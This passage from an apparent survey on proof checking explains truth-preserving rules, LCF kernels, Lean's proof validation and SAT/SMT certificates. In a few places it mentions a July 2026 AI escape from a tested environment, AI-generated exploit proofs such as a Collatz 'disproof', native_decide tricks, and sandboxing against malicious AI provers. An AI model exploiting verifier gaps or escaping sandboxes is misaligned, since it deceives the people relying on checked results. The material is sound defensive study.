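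A search that finds nothing can therefore do much more harm to the defender than to the mathematician. If no proof turns up, the mathematician has lost some computing time but wouldn't conclude that the statement is unprovable, because showing that takes a separate proof in a stronger theory. The defender usually goes on to rely on a system after a search finds no exploit. According to Kang and Kim, this happened before the escape of July 2026, when OpenAI relied on an environment it had tested and validated.

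Kang and Kim accept that real computers are finite but argue that this makes no practical difference. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so in principle one could check them all, and undecidability would not apply. But with billions of bits, nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of the states, and the rest remain untested, just as they would if there were infinitely many. The defender still needs a proof, for instance from an invariant.

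### When search gets into the rules

The theorem at the start of this section requires every rule to preserve truth. Programmers have adopted rules that don't on several occasions, usually for good practical reasons, and the results show why the requirement matters.

In Prolog, a programming language, a program is a list of facts and rules, and running it means searching for a proof of a query. The rules can express that something holds, but programmers often want to use the fact that something doesn't. A railway timetable, for instance, lists the trains that run, and readers infer that there are no others. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule that infers not-P if every possible proof of P fails.

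That rule takes the outcome of a search as its input, so searching and proving are no longer separate. If a heuristic misses a proof of P, or a time limit stops the search and the program counts this as failure, the program will falsely conclude not-P.

Even a perfect search does not make the rule truth-preserving. Suppose the only listed train leaves at nine. The rule lets us infer that no train leaves at ten, but if an unlisted train does leave then, the listed fact is true and the conclusion is false. If someone later adds that train to the list, we must withdraw the conclusion. An ordinary derivation, by contrast, remains a derivation however many premises we add.

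Clark justified this by saying that the database has an unwritten premise, that the listed facts are all the facts. Writing this premise out turns each "if" in the program into "if and only if", and the result is called the *completed database*. The absence of a ten o'clock train does follow from this database. So the theorem still holds, but the user must ask whether the extra premise is true. It may even be inconsistent. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, point out that completing a program whose only rule is "p if not p" gives "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction.

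Variables can also make Prolog give wrong answers. Apt and Bol give a two-line program in which 0 is zero and anything that isn't zero is positive. When asked whether 1 is positive, Prolog tries to prove that 1 is zero, fails, and answers yes. When asked whether anything is positive, it looks for something that is zero and finds 0, so "x is not zero" fails and it answers no. Most Prolog systems give both answers, so Apt and Bol conclude that Prolog is not sound.

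The order of steps changes the answer in a Prolog example from Chennai Mathematical Institute course notes, where a query asks for the members of a list that differ from 1. The query works if it first picks a member X and then tests that X is not 1. If it runs the test first, X has no value yet, so Prolog can make X equal to 1. The test then fails, and the query finds nothing, whatever the list contains.

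Clark's remedy was to allow the rule only for statements without variables. The programming system ECLiPSe enforces this automatically with the operator *~ +Goal*, which postpones a negated goal until its variables have values. Sometimes the variables never get values, and the computation gets stuck with negated goals that it isn't allowed to evaluate. The remedy therefore prevents wrong answers but also loses some others. Apt and Bol report that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will get stuck this way, though simple restrictions on how programs are written prevent it.

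*Skolemisation* is a milder case. Resolution works on clauses, which cannot express "there is", so a prover first replaces each such phrase with a new name. "Everybody loves somebody" becomes "x loves f(x)", where f(x) is meant to be somebody x loves. This step does not preserve truth. If all people love only themselves and f(x) means x's neighbour, the original is true and the replacement is false.

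Skolemisation does preserve satisfiability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If some interpretation makes the original true, we can keep the rest of it and reinterpret f so that it maps each person to somebody they love. This is enough for refutation, because if the Skolemised clauses lead to a contradiction, no interpretation makes the original clauses all true. But a clause that contains f is not a consequence of the original premises, which don't mention f. *Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* (2021) separates Skolemisation from inference by having the prover Skolemise first. It then counts a system as sound only if everything the system derives follows from the clauses it started with and uses no symbols that they lack.

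The argument also requires each name a prover introduces for "somebody" to be new. The prover may replace "somebody is a thief" with "c is a thief" and "somebody is not a thief" with "d is not a thief". If it used c both times, it would derive a contradiction from two statements that can both be true.

The third case comes from *unification*, the matching process inside first-order resolution. Unification should refuse to match a variable with a longer expression that contains it, since no finite expression can equal a longer version of itself. The test for this, called the *occurs check*, takes time, and most versions of Prolog omit it by default.

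Without the occurs check, a program can "prove" that if everybody loves somebody, then there is one person whom everybody loves. Two people who each love only themselves are a counterexample. The premise becomes "x loves f(x)". The negated conclusion is that for every y there is somebody who doesn't love y, which becomes "g(y) does not love y". To derive a contradiction from these clauses, the program sets x to g(y), and y then has to equal f(g(y)). The occurs check would reject this match because f(g(y)) contains y, but without the check the program accepts it and derives the empty clause.

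The mistake is in a single step, and changing the order of the search wouldn't fix it. A separate checker would catch it easily, because it could require the actual expressions that the program substituted for x and y, and no such expressions exist.

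## Proof assistants built around a small trusted kernel

A sound calculus derives nothing false, whatever order its rules are applied in. But a proof assistant is a large program, and a bug in it could mark a statement as proved when no sequence of rules derives it. There are two established ways to prevent this. In the *LCF architecture*, only a handful of functions, one for each inference rule, can create a theorem. Under the *de Bruijn criterion*, the system writes out the complete derivation so that a separate, simple program can check it. With either design, bugs in most of the code cannot make the results wrong.

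### Theorems that only the rules can build

In 1972 Robin Milner's team at Stanford wrote a proof checker for a logic that Dana Scott had devised and Milner had named LCF, the Logic for Computable Functions. The program kept every derivation in memory and easily ran out of space. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) reports that the lab's computer could address little more than one megabyte and that dozens of researchers shared it. After moving to Edinburgh, Milner built a successor that stored theorems but discarded the steps of their proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer erasing the start of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the rest.

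Without the proof steps, the program needs another way to tell a theorem from a formula that somebody merely typed in. Milner used an *abstract type*, a kind of data that most of a program can handle only through a fixed list of functions. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, give the example of a dictionary whose entries other code can look up or add to, but without access to how they are stored. In Edinburgh LCF, the abstract type was `thm`, the type of theorems, and the functions that produced theorems were the inference rules. Milner's group designed the programming language ML, whose strict type checking would enforce this restriction.

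Harrison (2001), in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, shows a complete kernel for equational logic, where every statement is an equation. Slightly simplified, its main functions are:

```
type thm                             (* contents hidden *)
axiom : formula -> thm               (* assume an equation *)
inst  : substitution -> thm -> thm   (* put terms for variables *)
refl  : term -> thm                  (* t = t *)
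sym   : thm -> thm                   (* s = t gives t = s *)
trans : thm -> thm -> thm            (* s = t, t = u give s = u *)
```

The arrows show the inputs and outputs, so `trans` takes two theorems and returns a third. There is one more rule, `cong`, which applies the same operation to both sides of equations, and a function that returns a theorem's statement.

Inside the kernel, a theorem is a pair consisting of a list of assumptions and an equation. `trans` compares the right side of its first equation with the left side of its second. If they are identical, it equates the two outer sides and merges the assumptions; otherwise, it raises an error. The `axiom` function accepts any equation but records it as an assumption, so entering 0 = 1 produces only "0 = 1, assuming 0 = 1".

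Programmers can build larger tools on top of these functions. For example, a program can simplify (a + 0) × (b + 0) by applying `inst` to the equation x + 0 = x to get a + 0 = a and b + 0 = b, then combining the two with `cong` to get (a + 0) × (b + 0) = a × b. The code that decides where to apply the equation stays outside the kernel.

Suppose a hostile programmer wants the theorem 0 = 1 with no assumptions. Writing the pair directly causes a compile error, because code outside the kernel cannot use a pair as a `thm`. Calling `trans` on two equations that don't fit together produces an error. The program can loop forever, but then it returns nothing. It can return a theorem the user didn't ask for, such as 0 = 0, but the user can see this by reading the theorem. Every value of type `thm` comes from finitely many calls to the rules, so it has a derivation even though nobody stored it, and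 the induction from the previous section applies.

An LCF tactic takes a goal and returns subgoals, together with a function that should turn proofs of the subgoals into a proof of the goal. A buggy tactic might reduce "A and B" to A alone. After the user proves A, the function has to derive "A and B" from it using the kernel's rules, so it will fail or return some other theorem. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, calls such tactics invalid and says that they waste the user's time but don't violate soundness.

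*On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool* (Arthan, 1991) describes plans at the British computer company ICL for an industrial version of HOL. Commercial proofs had millions of primitive steps, too many for people to check. The paper specifies only that nobody can use the tool to prove "false", not everything a user might want from it. The central requirement is that every operation preserve an invariant, namely that all the recorded theorems follow from the axioms. Only the kernel has to meet this requirement, so ICL could take an automatic proof procedure from research into industrial use without verifying it first.

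### Proofs that an outsider can check

Users of an LCF system have to trust its kernel. In a 2022 essay, Paulson contrasts this with the criterion that Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath was one of the earliest proof checkers. A system satisfies the criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The program reads the *proof object*, which spells out every step in the rules of the logic, rather than the *proof script*, the text with tactics that the user wrote.

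In systems such as Rocq and Lean, proof objects are part of the logic, because each proposition is a type and its proofs are the values of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The system checks a proof by checking that it has the right type, much as a compiler does.

An LCF system keeps the statements of its theorems, while a system with proof objects also keeps the derivations, which can be enormous. Paulson writes that proofs have grown as fast as computers, so it is still easy to run out of memory. He uses the 32 gigabytes in his own machine to run six proof engines alongside Isabelle to look for new proofs.

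The LCF approach and proof objects also require trust in different programs. A sceptic who doubts an LCF theorem can rerun the proof script, but must trust the kernel and the programming language that protects it. With a proof object, the sceptic can write a new checker and trust only that and the logic, without knowing how the original system worked or whether it was correct.

The two designs can be combined. An LCF system can record its rule calls and export them as a proof object, and systems with proof objects also have kernels that control what is admitted. As a further safeguard, Paulson would add proof scripts that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out. These can convince a mathematician who distrusts computers, and they can expose a wrong definition, because the proof then won't follow the expected line of reasoning. Readable scripts help less when nobody is going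 to read them, as with Anthropic's 2026 formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of Lean.

### From source text to kernel in Lean

Here is a small theorem in Lean, which says that "B and A" follows from "A and B":

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Lean first parses the text into a tree and expands any abbreviations (*macros*). The next stage, *elaboration*, translates the tree into Lean's core language and runs the tactics. In this example, `constructor` splits the goal into B and A, and the next two lines prove these from the second and first halves of h. The result is a *proof term*, Lean's name for a proof object, which amounts to "given h, return the pair (h.2, h.1)".

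The kernel then checks the term. Since h is a proof of "A and B", h.2 is a proof of B and h.1 is a proof of A, so the pair is a proof of "B and A". If a buggy tactic had swapped the halves, the pair would have proved "A and B" instead, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Elaboration can run arbitrary code, as the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains. A tactic may read files, start an external solver or send the goal to a language model, and users can write new tactics in Lean itself. The kernel's check does not depend on any of this being correct. Nor does it depend on the code that fills in details the user left out or the code that shows that recursive functions terminate. A mistake there may cause a proof attempt to fail, but the kernel still checks whatever term results.

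The theorem's statement is less well protected. Elaboration translates the statement too, and the kernel cannot check that the translation matches what the user meant. If a macro turned "B ∧ A" into "A ∧ B", the kernel would correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Lean also has a compiler, which turns definitions into fast programs. An ordinary proof, even one about a program, doesn't depend on the compiler. But *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who expects the compiled program to behave as proved must also trust the compiler.

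The argument so far assumes that code run during elaboration may be faulty but not malicious. A malicious tactic could interfere with the kernel, because the two normally run in the same process. When Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026, the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), said that only a malicious program inside that process could exploit the bug, and that such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted.

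How much checking a proof needs therefore depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

- The editor shows two blue check marks once the kernel has accepted a proof. This is enough for everyday work with honest authors.
- The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It exposes any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, even in an earlier theorem.
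- `lean4checker` reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again, which catches tactics that slipped a theorem past it.
- `comparator` builds the suspect proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it checks the term with one or more kernels and confirms that the statement matches one the user wrote separately.

`comparator` applies the de Bruijn criterion to the situation it suits best, because the prover's actions in the sandbox don't matter as long as it could not escape. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, has since announced a simpler command that also exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The command can use several additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked consistency proof (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

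### Computation inside proofs

A minimal kernel makes calculation slow. HOL Light has ten primitive rules, and none of them adds two numbers. To show that 12 × 12 = 144, a program outside the kernel must work through the digits and justify each step with those rules. Harrison lists arithmetic on very large numbers among the tasks that looked challenging for the LCF approach.

One remedy is to search outside the kernel and use the kernel only to confirm what the search finds. Harrison did something similar at Intel when verifying square-root algorithms for the Itanium processor. A general argument covered most inputs. The difficult ones that remained were the solutions m of equations such as 2^25·m = k² − 7. A program finds them by reasoning about odd and even numbers. The left side is even, so k must be odd, say k = 2j + 1. Substituting this and halving both sides gives 2^24·m = 2j² + 2j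 − 3. The left side is still even but the right side is odd, so this equation has no solutions. Other equations take more rounds of this reasoning. The program justifies every round through the kernel, so its final list of solutions is a theorem and nobody has to trust the program.

Some calculations are too long to write out step by step in a proof object, so type-theory systems like Lean and Rocq have kernels that can run functions. To prove that 1,009 is prime, for example, we can write a function that tries every divisor from 2 to 31, prove once that any number passing this kind of test is prime, and let the kernel run the test on 1,009. The proof object contains only an instruction to carry out the 30 divisions, not the divisions themselves. Lean's `decide` tactic produces proofs like this.

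Having the kernel evaluate functions makes it larger, and the evaluation has to be both correct and fast. Counting up from zero would be too slow for large numbers, so Lean's kernel also uses a library for big-integer arithmetic. A bug in that library could make the kernel accept a false calculation.

A user who needs still more speed can write `native_decide`, or `decide +native` in newer versions. Lean then compiles the test to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the trusted base also includes the compiler and every annotation that tells it to replace a slow definition with faster code, which might behave differently. According to the Lean Language Reference, external checkers can't check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each computation, so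 users can see which results they are trusting.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the function cuts a piece out of a string. By the logical definition, a one-byte piece at an astronomically distant position is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore "prove" both that the piece was empty and that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". From that contradiction it could derive any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

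Lean's editor displayed blue check marks beside a proof of Fermat's theorem that relied on a false axiom, which contradicts the rest of the system. The kernel had made no mistake, because the theorem does follow from that axiom. `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom, but a user who looked only at the check marks would have been misled. Lean's developers removed this discrepancy within five days.

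In December 2025, GasStationManager (2025), a member of Lean's online forum, warned in *Automated verification of native_decide* that several AI provers, including Aristotle and Claude Opus 4.5, were producing proofs with `native_decide`. Most of these uses were harmless, but telling them from exploits takes work. GasStationManager proposed counting a use as verified only if someone finds a proof of the same goal without `native_decide`, and asking AIs to look for that proof. The native computation would then be only a hint that the goal is probably true.

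Isabelle has a comparable feature, the *oracle*, which lets a trusted external program create theorems. Paulson described oracles in 2012 as a break with LCF. Isabelle tracks every theorem that depends on an oracle, and normal proofs never use oracles.

### How much belongs in the kernel

In July 2026 somebody used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. (The conjecture says that halving even numbers and replacing each odd N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1.) This prompted Paulson (2026) to ask, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, why the kernel needed the feature that contained the bug, a form of recursive data type called a *nested inductive type*.

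Simple type theory, the logic of the HOL systems, starts with very little, but developers can derive recursive data types and functions from it instead of postulating them. Paulson, who created Isabelle, names one passage after Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". Code outside the kernel carries out the derivations, so a bug in that code can make a derivation fail but leaves the logic safe.

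If the kernel accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1 as the definition of a function on the natural numbers, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. In an honest-toil system, the definition package must first prove that a function satisfying the equation exists. No such function does, so the proof fails and the system rejects the definition. For legitimate functions, the package proves existence by induction on a quantity that decreases with each recursive call. Paulson describes writing such packages as hard labour.

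In a *nonuniform* data type, the type of the elements changes from one level to the next. For example, a list might contain a number, then a pair of numbers, then a pair of pairs. Lean and Rocq build these types into their logic. *Nonuniform Datatypes* shows how to derive them in HOL systems without enlarging the logic, although many people thought that HOL systems could not support them at all.

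Lean also handles some features outside its kernel, which has no termination checker and no built-in support for pattern matching. The elaborator translates recursive definitions into uses of *recursors*, basic functions that come with each data type and always terminate. But the data types themselves are built into the kernel, including the nested ones that the Collatz "disproof" exploited, so Paulson's criticism applies to that part of it.

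The case for keeping data types in the kernel is mainly practical. A kernel with built-in data types can compute with them, which makes the short primality proof possible. The Lean Language Reference calls Lean's theory rich enough for research mathematics and simple enough for a small, efficient kernel. It also acknowledges that the kernel's equality test can fail to identify two expressions as equal even though both equal a third, and that specially constructed input can make the test run forever. These oddities can make the kernel fail to accept a valid proof, but they do not make it accept an invalid one.

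Paulson is equally critical of proof objects and considers it wasteful to keep them for a second checker. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, had accepted the Collatz "disproof".

Two days later, de Moura (2026) reported evidence on the other side in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The "disproof" needed two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda, and the nanoda bug had already been fixed in its current version. A search with an AI specialised in security then found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is fairly good evidence that a second checker works as a backup, though it doesn't answer Paulson's other point, that a smaller kernel would have had fewer places for such bugs.

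De Moura's main defence of proof terms is isolation. Lean's elaborator is "untrusted by design", and the kernel can check a term in a process of its own, where hostile code can't reach it. In a plain LCF system, tactics and kernel usually share a process, and only the programming language keeps them apart. Counting the lines in the kernel misses this part of the trusted base. For ordinary mistakes, the small kernel seems to me the stronger design,

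 but against a hostile prover the separate process matters more than the number of lines.

### Back doors and misleading displays

An LCF kernel is only as safe as the type system of the language it runs in. HOL Light runs in OCaml, where the function `Obj.magic` can give a value of any type any other type. A tactic that used it could turn an ordinary pair into a theorem. Systems that export proof objects don't need the type system to protect them from the prover, but their checkers must safely handle any file an attacker might write. `lean4checker` assumes that Lean's stored files have a valid structure, so a corrupted file might defeat it.

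Some systems also contain deliberate back doors. HOL systems have had a function, `mk_thm`, that turns any formula into a theorem, and it is the last item on Paulson's 2012 list of departures from LCF. Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel's check. Such features are convenient for developers, but anyone who accepts a proof from a stranger has to check that it doesn't use them.

Definitions can have the same effect. HOL88, an early version of HOL, put rules for checking definitions into its kernel. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, regards this as a significant step beyond the original LCF approach. Gordon recounts that the first versions of HOL's rules "seemed 'obviously correct'" but allowed contradictions. For example, the statement "all elements of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type, is true of a type with one element and false of the numbers.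 The early rules let a user define a constant c as this statement even though c's own type did not mention α. The user could then prove c true by choosing a one-element type for α, and false by choosing the numbers. An extra condition on definitions fixed this.

Even if the kernel is correct, a user can be misled about what the system has proved, because the code that prints formulas usually lies outside the kernel and may print the wrong thing. Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named this problem after Robert Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. The test is whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If a user changes the notation so that the number 4 appears as "5", the system can prove 2 + 2 = 4 and display "2 + 2 = 5". The theorem is correct, but anyone who types the displayed text into a fresh copy of the system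 gets a false statement.

A system can guard against this by reading back each formula before displaying it, and switching to a more explicit notation if the result differs from the original. Mark Adams, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Zero, proposed a related requirement called faithfulness. In a message to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota notes that Wiedijk and Adams both acted as malicious users to test existing systems, and doubts that highly interactive systems can be immune to such users.

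In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor who hides gaps in a verified operating system by tampering with how formulas are displayed, but he thought that designing a proof assistant against such threats "smacks of paranoia". Lean's developers now recommend `comparator` for any proof that may be malicious, which they say includes unreviewed work by AI. The user writes the statement separately, so a prover can't disguise it with custom notation. If the user's file relies on unfamiliar notation, some external checkers can print the statement in a raw form that ignores notation.

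## Certificates from solvers that are not trusted

SAT and SMT solvers are large programs, heavily optimised for speed, that their developers keep changing. Passing every inference through a kernel, as an LCF-style proof assistant does, would slow them down badly, and a proof that one release is correct would not cover the next. Instead, a solver can emit evidence for each answer, called a *certificate*, which a much simpler program uses to check the answer.

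Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, call it a "dirty little secret" that solvers are sometimes wrong. Testing cannot rule out bugs, and the best solvers use techniques that formal verification cannot yet handle. Checking certificates can also catch errors that verifying the solver would not prevent, such as those caused by a compiler bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit during the run. A solver known to have bugs can still be useful, because a certificate that passes the check shows that the particular answer is correct.

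### Certifying algorithms

Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer set out the general idea in a 2011 survey. An ordinary algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a witness w, which is its certificate. A simple test on x, y and w passes only if y is a correct output for x.

Suppose a tennis club wants to hold as many singles matches as possible at the same time. Anna will play anybody. Ben, Carl and Dora will also play one another, but Emil and Fay will play only Anna. A program proposes two matches, Anna against Emil and Ben against Carl. These pairings clearly work, but it is less obvious that three matches are impossible. The program gives a witness for this, which is that every possible match either involves Anna or is among Ben, Carl and Dora. Anna can play only one match at a time, and three people can play only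 one match among themselves, so two is the maximum.

The same kind of witness works for any number of players. It names some single players and some groups, such that every possible match involves one of the single players or stays inside one group. With s single players and groups of sizes g₁, g₂ and so on, there can be at most s + ⌊g₁/2⌋ + ⌊g₂/2⌋ + … matches, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) separately proves that such a witness guarantees the maximum and that the checking program tests it correctly. Neither proof involves the algorithm that found the matches. That algorithm is one of the more complex ones in LEDA, a software library built on this principle, but its checker fits on one page, according to *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013).

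### Reverse unit propagation

A SAT solver can back up a "satisfiable" answer by printing an assignment that makes every clause true, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has none to show. Take the four clauses from the earlier search example:

1. P or Q
2. not-P or Q
3. P or not-Q
4. not-P or not-Q

A checker could try all four assignments here, but a formula with a thousand letters has about 10^301 of them.

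The certificate therefore has to record some of the solver's reasoning. A modern SAT solver guesses values for variables and works out what those guesses force. When these guesses lead to a conflict, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the combination responsible, then backs up and continues. Heuristics decide which variable to guess, when to restart and which learned clauses to keep. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver eventually learns the empty clause. The simplest certificate lists the learned clauses in order, and the checker must confirm that each one follows from the formula and the clauses before it.

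*Unit propagation* repeatedly applies the rule that if all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, the remaining one must be true. To check a new clause by *reverse unit propagation* (RUP), the checker assumes that all the clause's alternatives are false and then propagates. The new clause passes if this makes an existing clause false.

For the four clauses, the solver can submit the lemma Q. The checker assumes not-Q. Clause 1 then forces P, which makes clause 2 false, so the checker accepts Q and adds it as clause 5. The solver next submits the empty clause, which is the contradiction. The empty clause has no alternatives to assume false, but clause 5 forces Q. Clause 3 then forces P, which makes clause 4 false. The checker accepts the empty clause, and the certificate is complete after two lines.

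A certificate that states the contradiction without intermediate steps fails the check. The checker has nothing to assume, and propagation gets stuck, as unit resolution did on these clauses, because every clause has more than one alternative. The claim is true, but the checker's only method of inference is too weak to confirm it in a single step. This weakness is deliberate, since it keeps the checker simple and leaves the search to the solver.

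In *Practical SAT Solving*, Iser and Schreiber (2025) explain why RUP is sound. If the existing clauses conflict with the assumption that the new clause is false, no assignment can make the existing clauses true and the new one false, so the new clause follows from the existing ones. They add that almost all the clauses learned by CaDiCaL, a leading solver, pass this test.

### DRAT and LRAT

Solvers discard many learned clauses to save memory. Certificates also record these deletions so that the checker can discard the same clauses. A mistaken deletion may make a later step fail, but it cannot make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable, because removing a clause never rules out an assignment.

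Some techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. For example, a solver might introduce a new letter X as an abbreviation for "P and Q" by adding three clauses: "X or not-P or not-Q", "not-X or P" and "not-X or Q". These clauses can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because any assignment that satisfies the original formula also satisfies them once X is given the same truth value as "P and Q".

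*DRAT*, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology", is a format that allows such steps. If a new clause fails the RUP test, the checker picks one of its alternatives, the *pivot*, and resolves the clause with every existing clause that contains the pivot's negation. Each result must pass the RUP test. If an assignment makes the old clauses true but the new one false, switching the pivot's value makes the new clause true. The switch could only break old clauses that contain the pivot's negation, and the test guarantees that each of those has another true alternative. Like Skolemisation, the step therefore preserves satisfiability, which is enough for a refutation.

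With DRAT, the checker still has to search for the clauses that propagate. *LRAT* certificates list them as hints. In the solvers' file format, with P as 1, Q as 2, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 at the end of each list, the example looks like this:

```
formula      DRAT      LRAT
 1  2 0      2 0       5 2 0 1 2 0
-1  2 0      0         6 0 5 3 4 0
 1 -2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The first LRAT line adds Q as clause 5, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The second adds the empty clause as clause 6, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. The checker goes through the hints in order and rejects the step if any of them fails. According to Iser and Schreiber, the gain in checking speed is often tenfold or more.

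Hints also make the checker simple enough to verify formally. Commonly, the solver writes a DRAT certificate, a fast unverified program called drat-trim converts it to LRAT, and a verified checker checks the LRAT certificate. A bug in drat-trim may produce hints that fail, but it cannot make the verified checker accept a false claim. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, included a verified checker that was almost as fast as drat-trim. The correctness proof of a newer checker, cake_lpr, extends to the machine code.

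*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a verified LRAT checker about eight times faster than cake_lpr on proofs of up to 150 megabytes. AI agents wrote its code and its correctness proof, and nobody reviewed either by hand. The theorem also covers parsing, so if the checker accepts, the input file contains a well-formed, unsatisfiable formula. Unlike cake_lpr, the checker relies on an ordinary compiler, which accounts for part of the speed but enlarges the trusted base.

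### Proof sizes and checking times

The best-known large certificate is a 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek. It shows that however the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red and blue, some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and verified checkers confirmed its SAT-related steps within a year.

Most certificates are far smaller, but their size still causes problems. In the Ramsey number proofs of *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025), the solver split any case whose proof file grew beyond 7 gibibytes. DRAT-trim could check files below that limit with at most 4 gibibytes of memory. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) extends DRAT with parameterized lemmas, so a certificate can prove a repeated pattern once and reuse it.

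The main track of the SAT Competition has required proofs of unsatisfiability since 2016. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues report that solvers had 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers had 45,000. If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. Checking generally took about as long as solving, but much less time with the LRAT proof format. Some runs crashed for lack of memory, partly because of large proofs.

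A solver can avoid storing a huge file by sending its certificate straight to the checker. *Happy Ending* (2024) used CaDiCaL and cake_lpr in this way to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. This added little to the running time.

Checking has also become practical for solvers that run on many processors at once, though it still adds overhead. SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, entered its parallel solver in the 2026 competition with and without real-time checking. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the checked version did significantly worse, but that version also used a different solver inside, so checking may not explain the whole gap. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified checker for this setting, with less than 20% overhead compared with unverified real-time checking.

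The SAT Competition now has separate categories for solvers that AI has written or tuned. According to its *Competition Tracks*, these solvers follow the same rules as other entries in their track, so an AI-written solver in the main track must also supply certificates. Techniques that cannot yet produce certificates go into an experimental track.

### SMT solvers and proof reconstruction

An SMT solver replaces statements such as "x > 0" with true-or-false variables and passes the resulting formula to a SAT solver. Specialised components add facts about the original statements, for example that x > 0 and x < 0 cannot both hold. The certificate must justify those facts too, along with every simplification the solver made beforehand.

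A solver can certify that a set of linear inequalities is contradictory by supplying a multiplier for each one. For 2x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2, it can supply 1, 2 and 1. Twice the second inequality plus the third gives 2x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first. *Farkas' lemma* guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear inequalities over the real numbers, and the checker only has to multiply and add.

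Other kinds of data need other rules, and no format for them is as standard as DRAT is for SAT. Bjørner and colleagues warn that some SMT proof systems are so complex that it is hard to tell whether they are consistent. Simply adding SMT rules to DRAT would be unsafe because DRAT's pivot steps rely on switching a literal's truth value freely, and a solver cannot do that with "x > 0" if other statements also constrain x.

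Philipp had AI agents extend z3, one of the most widely used SMT solvers, to emit certificates. If z3 cannot justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, which always fails the check. Verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries that the program verifier Verus generated from 20 packages of Rust code. Checking took about as long as the original verification. However, the certificate format was designed around these packages, so the result does not show how well it would work on other code.

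A proof assistant can also use an outside prover's work to rebuild the proof itself, which is called *proof reconstruction*. In Isabelle, the Sledgehammer tool selects facts that look relevant to the user's goal, translates them and sends them to several automatic provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer records which facts the proof used and usually runs a smaller prover inside Isabelle to prove the goal from those facts alone. That search is often short because it starts from a handful of facts instead of hundreds, and Isabelle's kernel checks the result as usual.

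*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) used outside provers on a much larger scale. It determined, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of distinct laws drawn from 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first law implies the second. People and automatic provers supplied the arguments, and Lean checked them all. Because implications can be chained, only 10,657 of the roughly eight million true ones needed a direct proof.

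### Wrong answers without certificates

Researchers look for solver bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a solver on huge numbers of generated inputs. Crashes are easy to notice, and testers can detect a wrong assignment by evaluating the formula with it. Without a certificate, they can catch a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer only if another solver returns a different answer or the formula has a known solution.

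Earlier fuzzing studies found dozens of soundness bugs in SMT solvers, most of them in z3. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) found another in z3 with a formula that mixes integers and cosines. In a very simple case from Philipp's tests, a set B contains 0, all its members come from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the union of B with itself has four members. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies these constraints, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable" with its default settings.

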